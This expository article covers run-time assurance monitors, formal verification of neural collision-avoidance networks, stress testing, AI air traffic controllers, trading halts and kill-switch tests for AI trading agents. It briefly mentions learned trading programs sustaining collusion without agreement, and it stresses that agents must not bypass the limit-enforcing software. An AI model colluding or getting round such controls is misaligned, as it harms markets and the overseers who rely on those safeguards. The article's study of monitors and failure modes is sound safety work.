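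The monitor has to act early because a system can be within its safety limits but already unable to avoid breaking them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet crashed but cannot brake in time. The complex controller may therefore act only while the backup could still keep the system safe after the worst possible delay.

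In the simplest version, the monitor checks each command before it takes effect. It predicts the state the command would lead to and determines whether the backup could keep the system safe from there. If so, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup acts.

The proof works one step at a time. The system starts in a safe state, and each step either leads to a state that the monitor has checked or uses the backup, which by design never leaves the safe states. So the system stays safe as long as the assumptions hold. The proof does not depend on how the complex controller makes its decisions, so the controller can be a neural network, and engineers can retrain it without repeating the proof.

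Suppose an AI planner guides one of two aircraft that are closing at 900 knots, or 0.25 nautical miles a second. They must stay five miles apart, and detecting the conflict and completing the avoiding manoeuvre takes up to 60 seconds. The aircraft could close by 15 miles in that time, so the backup must take over by the time they are 20 miles apart. If it takes over at 19 miles, they could end up four miles apart.

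The 60 seconds must include every delay. If the monitor relies on a radar that updates every 12 seconds and the engineers forgot to count that delay, the aircraft may be three miles closer than they appear, and the switch has to happen at 23 miles.

Suppose a trading algorithm can add $2 million of exposure a second, and the firm needs five seconds to detect a problem and stop it. The algorithm can add $10 million in that time, so the switch must trip at $90 million to keep exposure within a $100 million cap.

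The $2 million a second has to be a maximum, because an algorithm that reached $6 million a second in a burst would end up at $120 million. Pre-trade controls can enforce the maximum, for example by allowing at most 40 orders a second of up to $50,000 each.

A trading firm's software can also check each order before sending it, count unfilled orders as if they had already traded, and block any order that would break the cap. The firm then needs no margin for delay. An aircraft has no equivalent option because of its momentum. With either method, the cap limits the firm's exposure but not its losses. If the market fell 10%, a firm holding $100 million of shares would still lose $10 million.

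A filter can also adjust a command instead of switching to a backup. It might cut a $50,000 order to $30,000 if the cap allows no more. Hobbs and colleagues describe vehicle filters that make the smallest change needed for safety. These intervene more smoothly than a switch but generally need more computing power.

### What breaks the guarantee

A monitor with a faulty sensor applies its rule correctly to wrong data. If a firm's position data arrive ten seconds late while an algorithm is adding $2 million a second, the firm's actual position is $20 million larger than the monitor shows. If the algorithm uses the same data, a single fault causes errors in both systems, which is called a common-cause failure.

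Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter jets up before they hit the ground, could in principle roll a jet upside down and fly it into the ground if its navigation unit failed. Its designers therefore required it not to act when a system it depends on has failed. This prevents such a crash but leaves the pilot without Auto GCAS's protection until the fault clears.

The guarantee also fails if the engineers' model of the world is wrong. If the two aircraft are actually closing at 960 knots, they cover 16 miles in the 60 seconds and end up four miles apart. Engineers can allow for this by proving safety across a range of speeds, winds and delays. A wider range makes the proof more robust but also makes the backup take over earlier and more often. One pilot in the research for Auto GCAS thought a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them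 without its protection.

Finally, there may be no safe backup. A drone with rotors can land and stay on the ground. An aeroplane can circle, but only until it runs out of fuel, so the monitor must also track fuel. A trading firm halfway through a hedge may have no fully safe choice, because finishing the hedge means relying on an algorithm it no longer trusts.

Backups can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence. A design with separate backups might avoid the ground first and cross the geofence. A combined backup could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost more and take longer to develop.

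A series of actions can end badly even when each one is safe on its own. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most earlier work checks for immediate dangers such as collisions, but not whether the vehicle can still finish its journey within its remaining budget. Similarly, an aircraft could make several safe diversions and then lack the fuel to reach another airport if its destination closed.

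### From Simplex to an aviation standard

ASTM, an American standards organisation, publishes a standard for run-time assurance, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered drones. The second, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems more generally. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to showing in advance that a complex function is correct.

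A safety assessment sets the level of rigour that each part of the safeguard must meet. If a network's mistakes could crash the aircraft, most of the burden of proof therefore shifts from the network to the monitor, the switch and the backup. This works well when the danger depends on something easy to measure, such as height above the ground. It helps less with a camera system that detects runways, because a monitor that could reliably check the system's results would have to recognise runways itself.

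In *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, a 2020 slide deck, Collins Aerospace treats a learned component as the standard's "complex function". It accepts that the component may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the architecture to keep that behaviour from affecting safety. The architecture protects only against the dangers that the monitor covers. For example, a network checked only by a ground-collision monitor could still steer into another aircraft.

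Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who explained the thinking behind the second edition, included employees of the FAA and Boeing. The method is therefore familiar to the people who would have to approve it, but each applicant must still convince the regulator that its own monitor and backup are good enough.

Even the backup can be a neural network if the monitor checks its plans. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design in which the backup keeps generating escape routes, and the monitor simulates each one to check that it ends somewhere safe, such as a holding circle. The monitor stores the latest route that passes, and the aircraft flies it if the next one fails. The proof therefore depends on the simulation and the holding circle, not on what the network does. However, small errors in the simulation grow as the escape route gets longer, which weakens the proof.

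### ACAS X and the proofs about its table

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems designed to succeed TCAS, which uses hand-written rules. For ACAS X, engineers specified probabilities for how aircraft move and penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then worked backwards from possible collisions to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and stored the results in a very large table. The table comes from optimisation rather than training on data, so ACAS X in this form has no learned component.

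In 2015, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University published proofs about the version that gives climb and descend advisories. They modelled an encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. For each advisory, they identified the positions and speeds from which it would provably keep the aircraft apart, assuming that the pilot responded within stated limits and the other aircraft flew straight. They compared the table with these results and found situations in which its advice could lead to a near collision even under those assumptions.

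A counterexample does not always mean that the designers made a mistake. A table that minimises expected cost can accept a small risk in a rare situation to avoid many needless alerts, which pilots may learn to ignore. The proof identifies where the table takes such a risk, so that the designers can decide whether it is acceptable. (Other researchers have looked for failures of ACAS X by searching through simulated encounters.)

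### Proving one decision of a neural network

ACAS Xu, the variant for drones, can advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or report that the drone is clear of conflict. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early version of its table in about one-thousandth of the space. These networks have become a standard test case for proofs about neural networks.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues produced the first major results in *Reluplex* (2017). They proved, for example, that certain networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when the aircraft is close and on a collision course.

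Most nodes in these networks add up their inputs, then pass on the total if it is positive or output zero if it is negative. A tiny network shows how a proof can work. Its first node computes max(0, *x*), its second computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is the first minus the second. The goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when *x* is at most 1.

A solver searches for a counterexample, an *x* of at most 1 that gives an output above 1. Each of the two nodes either passes on its total or gives zero, so there are four combinations. In each one, the network reduces to linear equations that the solver can check completely. None of the four allows a counterexample, so the claim holds for all of the infinitely many possible values of *x*.

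Each extra node doubles the number of combinations. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such nodes, which gives about 2 × 10^90 combinations, far too many to check one by one. Earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20 nodes in a single layer.

Reluplex makes a choice for a node only when it has to, and for many nodes it never does. (It builds on the simplex method for solving linear problems, which is unrelated to Sha's Simplex architecture.) In the worst case the work still grows exponentially, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the method's main limit.

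*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the approach to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. Newer tools can handle much larger networks than Reluplex could, but they usually check a narrower property, such as whether small changes to one particular image would change how the network classifies it.

It can also be hard to state formally what should be proved. "The other aircraft is more than ten miles away" is easy to write as a condition on the network's inputs, but nobody can write "there is a runway in this picture" as a condition on pixels. The same problem rules out a comparable proof for a trading agent that reads the news, because nobody can write a formula that specifies when the agent has understood an article.

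### Proving a whole encounter

A network can satisfy every property in the Reluplex paper and still cause a collision, because it issues a new advisory every second and a sensible turn now can lead to a bad one ten seconds later. A closed-loop proof covers the whole sequence of advisories, including how the aircraft moves after each one.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof for all the speeds and angles the networks were meant to handle. They assumed favourable conditions: perfect sensors, a drone that responds instantly to commands, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed.

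Their method adds a step that rounds the drone's situation to the nearest point on a grid before it goes to a network, which leaves a finite number of cases. They then started from every possible near collision, meaning two aircraft at the same altitude less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time. If no chain of advisories led back to a normal starting position, the rounded system was safe. When they found a chain, they tested it on the original networks without rounding.

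| Speeds in knots | Result |
|---|---|
| Drone 59–711, other aircraft 0–711 | Near collisions in the original system, usually found within a minute |
| Drone 592–711, other aircraft 0–711 | Rounded system proved safe after 3.7 million cases |
| Drone 563–592, other aircraft 0–711 | Near collision in the original system with the drone at 571 |
| Drone 59–711, slow other aircraft | Near collision in the original system with the other aircraft at 231 |

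In one case, a faster aircraft was approaching from behind and the drone was already moving out of its way, but the networks commanded a turn back into its path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. The other aircraft was then passing directly behind the drone, where the angle that describes its position jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, so a small movement caused a large change in the network's input.

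Random simulation would probably have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million. With both aircraft at the same altitude, only about 17 encounters per batch ended in a near collision on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, most batches had none.

An earlier closed-loop proof showed that a simplified version of the system was safe, but only with each aircraft at one fixed speed, and it took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's method reached the same result at those speeds, for larger networks, in about a minute. Other earlier closed-loop proofs covered only small sets of starting positions.

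A failure found under ideal conditions is more conclusive than a proof of safety under the same conditions. If a system causes a near collision even when its sensors are perfect and its instructions are followed instantly, it has a real defect. A system proved safe under those conditions may still fail when a sensor is noisy or a response is slow.

The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet a second, the fastest case it covers, can pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, and so between two checks. Bak and Tran say they could close this gap by enlarging the danger zone.

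The proof applies only to the rounded system, but engineers could install the rounding step on the aircraft so that it uses the same system the proof covers. Bak and Tran suggest that the method could suit certification because it only has to run the network, and so works with networks of any size.

This kind of proof requires a network with few inputs. Five inputs with 100 possible values each give ten billion combinations, which a computer can check. A picture of 1,000 pixels, each black or white, gives about 10^301 combinations, which is too many to check one by one.

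### Models of an approaching halt

Economists' proofs about trading halts derive a halt's effect on prices from assumptions about how investors behave. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) shows that the prospect of a halt can lead investors to trade earlier, which can make prices swing more.

Suppose a fund plans to sell 50,000 shares now and another 50,000 in an hour, and each sale lowers the price by 1%. If the fund fears a halt within the hour, it may sell all 100,000 shares now and lower the price by 2%. When many funds do this, they make the halt more likely. The argument assumes that investors need to trade and can choose when, because a fund that could just as easily sell next week has no reason to hurry.

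Subrahmanyam also considers a halt that stops trading on a large market and a smaller one together. Some traders move to the smaller market before the halt. Prices then swing more and trading becomes easier there, while the reverse happens on the large market. A halt that covers every exchange can therefore still affect trading before it begins.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) models investors who trade continuously to share risk. The more optimistic ones borrow to buy extra shares. Suppose one of them has $100, borrows $100 and buys $200 of shares. While the market is open, this investor can sell some shares whenever the price falls. During a halt they can't, and a 50% fall before trading resumed would wipe out their own $100. Borrowers therefore sell before the halt to less optimistic investors, who will buy only at a lower price.

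In this model, a circuit breaker lowers the share price, makes it more volatile and increases the chance that the breaker will trigger, which is known as the magnet effect. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), also finds this effect, along with a burst of trading near the threshold, and reports that market data support the predictions. But there have been few halts to study, as the record of March 2020 shows.

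According to a later summary of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023), a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading shares risk and how much is irrational speculation. A halt does harm when it blocks risk sharing and may do good when it blocks speculation. Even this research does not conclude that regulators should abolish circuit breakers, and Chen told MIT Sloan that he wanted to understand whether China could have designed its failed breaker differently.

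Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare a market crash to a bank run, because people sell when they expect others to sell. A halt is the standard tool against such a spiral, although the paper too calls circuit breakers "ill-understood". A model in which prices fall only because of news about companies leaves out this spiral, and with it one of the main benefits a halt could have.

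Another option is to change what triggers the halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also finds a magnet effect, but the effect is weaker when the halt depends on volatility rather than on how far prices have fallen. With a price threshold, everyone can see how much further the market has to fall before trading halts.

These economists mostly disagree about which investors matter, and each conclusion may be correct for a market with the investors it assumes. None of the models described here includes a malfunctioning algorithm, but if one pushed prices down, people and other programs might still hurry to sell.

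### Why nobody has a safety proof for a market

To prove that a switch at 20 miles is early enough, engineers need to know how far two aircraft can travel in 60 seconds. The aircraft's engines and aerodynamics set that limit, and installing a monitor does not change it. In a market, however, how fast prices fall depends on people and programs that can learn about the safeguard and respond to it.

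Suppose prices have never fallen by more than 1% a minute, and an exchange needs one minute to stop trading. A halt triggered by a 7% fall will then limit the total fall to 8%, provided prices don't start falling faster than they have before. But they might, if traders sell faster as the fall approaches 7%. The exchange can measure the new speed and move the threshold, but traders can adapt again.

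Economic models deal with this by assuming that investors have already adapted in a way the economist can calculate. The resulting theorem is valid for those investors, but it may not apply to AI agents whose owners will retrain them on data that include the latest halt.

A proof that assumed nothing about how participants behave would have to cover the case where every holder sells at once and every buyer leaves, and no threshold makes that case safe.

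Safety is also harder to define for a market than for aircraft. Two aircraft 100 feet apart are in danger however they got there, but a 20% fall in a share price may correctly reflect a fall in the company's value. A trading halt is only a partial backup, because investors still own their shares, which may be worth less when trading resumes.

Aviation has the same difficulty when the other pilot adapts. Bak and Tran note that no such system could be safe against a faster aircraft whose pilot is trying to cause a collision. Their proof assumes that the other aircraft flies straight, which is reasonable for most traffic because nearly all pilots want to stay apart. Traders have no such shared interest, and some can profit from knowing when a rival's safeguard will force it to sell.

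Exchanges and firms can still prove narrower claims about the software they control. Every trade on an exchange passes through its matching engine, so the exchange can prove that the engine never completes a trade outside the price band. A firm can prove that no order above $500,000 leaves its systems. These guarantees hold however an AI agent behaves, provided the agent cannot change or bypass the software. They do not ensure that anyone will buy at the bottom of the band.

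## Simulation and stress testing

A simulator can test a safeguard in a near collision or a market crash a million times without hurting anyone. The results are only as reliable as the simulator's model of how pilots, aircraft or traders behave. Aviation engineers can build that model from large amounts of radar data. In finance, where traders react to each other and to the safeguard, the models are much less settled.

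### Simulated encounters and the risk ratio

Aircraft come close to colliding too rarely for engineers to test a collision avoidance system on real cases. They therefore build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they pass near each other. They search months of radar recordings for pairs of aircraft that came close, then note each aircraft's altitude, speed, turn rate and climb rate, and how these changed from second to second. A computer uses the model to generate millions of new encounters that resemble the recorded ones.

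MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which built the main American models, separates encounters in which a controller is likely to intervene from those in which the pilots rely on seeing each other. A controller's instruction links the two flight paths, so a model that generated each path independently would misrepresent the first kind of encounter.

The simulator runs each encounter with and without the safeguard and counts the near collisions, usually defined as aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is the probability of a near collision with the safeguard divided by the probability without it. The figures in this example are invented.

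| Outcome in 1 million encounters | Near collisions |
|---|---|
| Without the system | 2,000 |
| Prevented by the system | 1,850 |
| Not prevented | 150 |
| Caused by the system in encounters that would have been safe | 50 |
| With the system | 200 |

The risk ratio is 200 divided by 2,000, or 0.10, so the system reduces the risk of a near collision by 90%. The ratio would be the same if the system had failed to prevent all 200 near collisions and caused none. Engineers report the near collisions a system causes separately from those it fails to prevent, because a system that steers safe aircraft into danger needs a different fix from one that reacts too late.

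The ratio also depends on how the simulated pilots behave. If they follow 70% of advisories, and ignoring the rest leaves the risk unchanged, the ratio is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.37. That is nearly four times the remaining risk when pilots follow every advisory, with the same software. EUROCONTROL's radar study found that real pilots often respond late or wrongly, so a ratio that assumes perfect pilots mostly measures the software.

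Near collisions can be common even when the ratio is low, because their number rises in proportion to the number of encounters. The encounter model describes traffic in the years when the radar data were collected. Engineers would have to rebuild it if drones, or an AI planning tool that packed flights more tightly, changed how aircraft encounter one another.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

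In nearly all randomly sampled aircraft encounters, nothing goes wrong, so adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search for the encounters in which something does. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues described the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015) and tried it on a prototype of ACAS X, which looks up its advice in a computed table.

An ordinary simulation randomly selects how quickly a pilot responds and when each aircraft turns, climbs or descends. In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm chooses these events at each time step. It receives a large reward if the aircraft nearly collide, a penalty for each unlikely event it chooses, and a penalty based on the distance by which the aircraft miss each other. Over many trials, it more often tries the choices that have scored well so far.

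The penalty for unlikely events keeps the search realistic. Suppose one path to a near collision needs a single event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another needs five events with a probability of 1 in 10 each. Each event in the second path is more common, but together they have a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the first path is 100 times more likely. The algorithm adds the logarithms of the probabilities (−3 for the first path and −5 for the second) and favors the path with the higher total.

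The search found near collisions in encounters involving two or three aircraft. It found more of them than random sampling did, and those it found were more likely to occur. They usually had several causes at once. For example, two aircraft might cross in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an advisory, or one might manoeuvre suddenly when the other was already close.

A later version of the method runs ACAS X and TCAS through the same encounters and searches for cases where ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. Regulators deciding whether to replace one system with another need to know about these cases, because a new system can have a lower overall risk ratio and still do worse in some kinds of encounter.

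Adaptive stress testing finds likely failures but does not estimate the overall failure rate, and a search that finds no failures may have missed some. In this case, the search uses machine learning and ACAS X does not. But the method needs no access to the inside of the system under test, so engineers could use it on a neural network, or on a trading agent with late prices, rejected orders and false headlines as the disturbances. Assigning probabilities to those market disturbances would be difficult. Radar data show how often aircraft turn suddenly, but nobody has a comparable record of how often a false headline coincides with a delayed price feed, so the "most likely" failure would depend heavily on guesses.

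### Project Bluebird's AI controllers

Software that gives instructions to aircraft needs to be tested in a simulation that covers much more than a single encounter. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a digital twin, or computer replica, of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre handles. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. The twin can run one sector at about 50 times real speed.

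The twin includes a learned model of how aircraft climb and descend, which produces a range of plausible paths. In a week of data from July 2019, its single best prediction of how fast a Boeing 737-800 would descend was wrong by 566 feet a minute on average, compared with 1,009 for the standard European model. Even the smaller error, if it lasted, would use up the usual 1,000 feet of vertical separation in under two minutes. An AI controller therefore has to give instructions that stay safe when its predictions are wrong.

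*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes Machine Basic Training, which tests AI agents on the exam exercises that NATS uses for trainee controllers. Each agent handled three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen. Instructors graded each run, and a separate assessor decided whether the agent was satisfactory in each area.

| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
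|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

A trainee has to be satisfactory in every area, so both agents failed. The assessors noted that neither agent had let aircraft come closer than the minimum distance. But the agents failed on safety because they did not meet the standard NATS teaches, which is to give fail-safe instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more.

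Suppose one aircraft needs to climb from 30,000 to 36,000 feet while another crosses its path at 34,000. If a controller clears the first aircraft all the way up, it will probably pass well behind the other, but nothing prevents a conflict if the wind changes or the radio fails. A controller who first clears it only to 33,000 feet has ensured separation even if either happens. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk had not ensured separation in this sense, though it would have received a perfect score on a test that counted only near collisions.

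Human grading is also imperfect. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by trainees. Their agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect, and they were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees. That is respectable for a judgement of skill, but two assessors could still disagree about a borderline candidate. The exam has no fixed pass mark because the assessor weighs the written evidence as a whole.

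In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for CANSO, the trade body of air traffic control providers, Richard Cannon of NATS says the developers had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam. The agent then struggled with long-term planning, which Cannon blames on processing power rather than the agent's method. The examiners were right to fail it because keeping up with the traffic is part of the job, though Cannon's diagnosis may be the right one for the developers.

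Neither agent has a learned component. Hawk follows hand-written rules, and Falcon uses optimisation to search for efficient routes. Pepper and colleagues say the project has developed five mature agents, some of which use reinforcement learning, but the two exam rounds tested only the rules-based and optimisation-based ones. The exam also left out radio communication, which the agents handled through software, and the twin does not yet cover radio failures or aircraft straying into controlled airspace, the situations in which a fallback matters most.

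The next step is a live shadow trial, in which an agent receives real traffic data but its instructions never reach a pilot. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) says the project aims to hold the world's first such trial of a sector, and Aerospace America reported that the partners planned it for 2026. NATS's March update, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), reports two awards but no trial results.

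In a shadow trial, as soon as the agent's instructions differ from the human controller's, the real aircraft stop matching its plan. The digital twin can avoid this by simulating the aircraft inside the agent's sector and replaying the real traffic everywhere else. But the neighbouring sectors then do not respond to the agent, so no controller there objects if it hands over three aircraft at once.

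### Learned controllers for drones

Researchers have put learned components in control of simulated drone traffic, which is relatively simple. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to keep small drones apart in an air traffic simulator. A general-purpose model with no extra training had a high rate of near collisions and seldom completed its flights safely. Further training on the task reduced near collisions, both among drones that used the model and between those drones and ones that followed fixed rules. A model that describes separation rules well may therefore still be a poor controller, and only a test in moving traffic will show this.

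*Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) trained drones by reinforcement learning and evaluated them in 300 simulated episodes. Collisions were rare, and the paper suggests that they arose in dense traffic, when one drone's manoeuvre confused or delayed the others. Even if there had been no collisions in 300 episodes, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 100, by the 3/*n* rule for failure-free tests. A test of this size is large enough to compare two training methods but far too small to justify approving either.

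### What European trading firms must test

RTS 6 requires several kinds of test before and after an algorithm goes live. Conformance tests check that it communicates correctly with an exchange, for example that it correctly processes a notice that only half its order has traded. The firm must also test how the algorithm behaves in an environment separate from live trading. Knight Capital's loss in 2011, when a desk quoted live prices from test data, helps to justify this rule. The algorithm then starts live trading under preset limits, such as those on order sizes, positions and the number of venues.

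Once a year, the firm must also show that its systems can handle twice the peak message and trade volumes of the previous six months. ESMA considers the message test fairly straightforward. The trade test is harder because it covers the whole cycle, from generating an order to processing the completed transaction, so ESMA asks for a reasonable level of assurance.

Firms test at twice their peak message volume from the previous six months, which may be too low if that period was calm. If a firm's busiest day had 10 million messages, it would test for 20 million, and a crash that produced 30 million would exceed anything it had tried. RTS 7 is stricter for exchanges, requiring capacity for twice the peak of the previous five years.

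The volume test also measures only capacity, so a system that processes 20 million messages without slowing down can pass even if the orders it sends are bad ones. RTS 6 requires firms to make sure that an algorithm keeps working in stressed markets and that they can switch it off if necessary, but it lets them choose the stressed conditions. For an algorithm with a learned component, that choice largely determines which faults the test can reveal.

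ESMA says firms should consider retesting after changes such as new kill-switch logic, new alert triggers, a different data supplier or a retrained model. This is sensible because a change to the data feed can disable a safeguard even if the safeguard itself hasn't been changed.

### Replaying a crisis

The obvious way to stress-test a trading algorithm is to feed it recorded prices and orders from a turbulent period, such as March 2020. Replaying data this way is good at finding ordinary faults, such as mishandling a trading halt, a gap in the data or prices that arrive out of order.

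A simulator that replays recorded market data does not show how other traders would react to a firm's orders. Suppose a kill switch has stopped a faulty algorithm, and the firm now has to sell 700,000 unwanted shares at about $50. The recording shows buyers for 50,000 shares a minute near that price, so in the simulation the firm sells everything in 14 minutes at almost no loss. In a real market, other traders would notice the selling and lower their bids. If the price fell steadily by 3% during the sale, the firm would receive about 1.5% less on average, a loss of about $525,000.

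Replay can also fail to test the safeguard. In a live market, an algorithm stuck in a buying loop pushes up the price until a collar or a trading pause stops it. In a replay, the price follows the recording however much the algorithm buys, so the collar may never trigger, and the test report would show no breach. This matters little for an algorithm that trades small amounts in a busy market, because its orders would hardly have moved the price.

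Language models may also perform better in replays of past crashes than in new ones, because their training data can include the outcome. A model trained on text from after March 2020 has probably learned that shares recovered within months. In a replay of that crash, it may avoid selling for that reason, but that information won't be available in a new crash. Removing dates and company names only partly helps, because the model may still identify the crash from the pattern of events.

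### Markets made of AI traders

In an agent-based market, simulated traders trade with each other, so their orders affect prices. For decades, economists have built such markets with traders that follow simple rules. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, used language models as the traders. Each was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a different instruction, such as to provide quotes or to profit from mispricing. In every round, the traders received recent prices and outstanding orders, gave an estimate of the share's value, and placed their own orders.

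Lopez-Lira ran the market for 15 rounds with eight traders: two ordinary investors, two optimists, two market makers and two speculators. The share paid an expected dividend of $1.40 a round and cash earned 5%, so the share's fundamental value was $28 ($1.40 divided by 0.05).

| Starting price | Compared with the fundamental value | Price after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $14 | Half | Moved towards $28 |
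| $56 | Double | Stayed well above $28 |

In the overpriced market, many traders also kept their estimates of the share's value well above $28. Lopez-Lira concludes that under these conditions the models corrected an underpriced share better than an overpriced one. This may be partly because the market contained two optimists and no pessimists. No one could sell shares they did not own, which limits how far sceptics can push a price down.

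He also found that the traders stuck closely to their instructions, even when doing so lost them money. A human trader who keeps losing tends to reconsider, but an agent may keep following a badly written mandate, and its firm would then depend on loss limits to stop it. Firms should therefore test agents with badly written instructions as well as adverse market conditions.

Lopez-Lira measured the prices, valuations and orders only for eight copies of GPT-4o trading a single stock, and that model was several generations old by late 2026. His wider concern that firms using similar models might all react alike and destabilise real markets is an inference. The experiment could not test it directly because it had no mixed group of models for comparison. He also describes a 100-round stress scenario, but discusses results only for the two markets in the table.

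The most useful part for a firm may be a simpler procedure, in which Lopez-Lira varied the share price from a tenth of its fundamental value to three and a half times that value, kept everything else the same, and recorded at each step whether an agent bought, sold or held. A firm could use this to find the price at which its agent's decision changes and set limits accordingly. It would still have to repeat the procedure for news, volatility and the agent's own losses, and for combinations of them.

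Other simulated traders learn by trial and error. In May 2026, the European Central Bank published a working paper on learning agents and runs. Such an agent can join a run without panicking. For example, waiting might pay 20 points with a probability of 70% and 2 points otherwise, an average of 14.6, while selling early always pays 8. An agent that gets 2 points the first time it waits may estimate that selling pays more, and if it stops experimenting, it will never correct that estimate. Learning can also lead to collusion. Lopez-Lira cites work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading programs learned to sustain collusion, and so earn higher profits, without any agreement to do so. Order limits would not catch this because each order looks normal.

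The Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and the Bundesbank have started building a simulated market in *Project Logos*, announced on 4 June 2026. Language models will act as portfolio managers, and researchers will compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The comparison could help show whether language models behave more alike than other traders do, a question that Lopez-Lira's experiment left open.

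BIS's poster *Project Logos* lists five aims, including finding what drives correlated behaviour, testing whether stress amplifies it, and exploring interventions. The planned outputs are a working prototype and a report. In late August BIS still described the project as ongoing and gave no findings. Logos is about how managers allocate money between assets, so even its final report may say little about faults in the software that sends orders, such as the one at Knight.

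### Exercises across many firms

A single firm's stress test usually treats the rest of the market as given. The Bank of England tried to account for other firms' responses in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which ended with a report in November 2024. About 50 banks, insurers, funds and clearing houses worked through the same imaginary shock, lasting ten business days, and told the Bank what they would do. The Bank then combined their answers, worked out the effect on markets, and went back to them for a second round.

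The exercise revealed conflicts between firms' plans that no firm could have seen alone. Some funds planned to borrow more from banks than those banks told the Bank they would lend. Many firms also planned to sell corporate bonds at the same time, in larger amounts than the market could easily absorb. The exercise was exploratory, and the Bank did not give firms a pass or fail. In December 2025, the Bank launched a second exercise, on private equity and private credit.

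Neither exercise was designed for AI agents, and the method would need large changes to cover them. Staff can describe what they would do over a day, but they may not know what their agent would do in the next second, and ten London trading days contain about 306,000 seconds. The agents would therefore have to take part themselves. Firms would not want to hand over their models, so each could run its agent on its own computers and connect it to a shared simulated exchange that receives only its orders. Exchanges already run test systems that members connect to, so most of the infrastructure exists.

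The organisers would also need to know which agents share an underlying model, because 20 firms using three models behave more like three traders than 20. The companies that supply the models would have to take part, or at least allow an exercise in which one of their models goes offline. Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, the organisers would need to repeat the exercise. If agents caused a crash in one run out of 50, the organisers would want to know what was different about that run.

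Getting rival firms and their suppliers to agree to this would probably be harder than building the software. A smaller version, with five or six firms and one type of bond, would still be more informative than another questionnaire. BIS hopes Logos will leave a reusable basis for later studies, and this would be a good use of it.

### Testing a kill switch or a fallback

Many tests of safeguards check only that the equipment works. For example, a firm might press the kill switch when trading is quiet and record a success once the orders are cancelled. A more convincing test would start with a fault in the system that the safeguard is supposed to control. At a trading firm, testers might make an agent lose its record of its own purchases or feed it prices that are ten seconds old. At an air traffic control centre, they might submit a flight plan that the software cannot interpret.

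The type of fault matters in a test because some faults stop the backup as well as the main system. Before August 2023, NATS could easily have passed a test that switched off its main flight-plan computer, because the backup would have taken over. But sending both computers a flight plan with two waypoints of the same name would have stopped them both. Testers should also remove the backup and see whether people can carry on without it. For an airspace planning tool such as SMART, managers would have to handle a full day's traffic without the tool or its standby, using the methods they would use in a real outage.

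Tests also need realistic delays. Suppose a faulty agent adds $1 million of exposure a second. In an announced drill, the alert takes five seconds, the supervisor's decision five and the cancellation one, so exposure reaches $11 million. In an unannounced test during a night shift, the alert and cancellation take just as long, but the supervisor needs 60 seconds to work out which agent is responsible, so exposure reaches $66 million. A firm with a $25 million limit would pass the drill but fail the unannounced test, even though the switch worked perfectly in both.

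One successful test proves little. To be 95% confident that a shutdown works at least 99% of the time, a firm needs 299 successful tests in a row. It can automate most of these in a simulator and hold unannounced tests with real staff only a few times a year.

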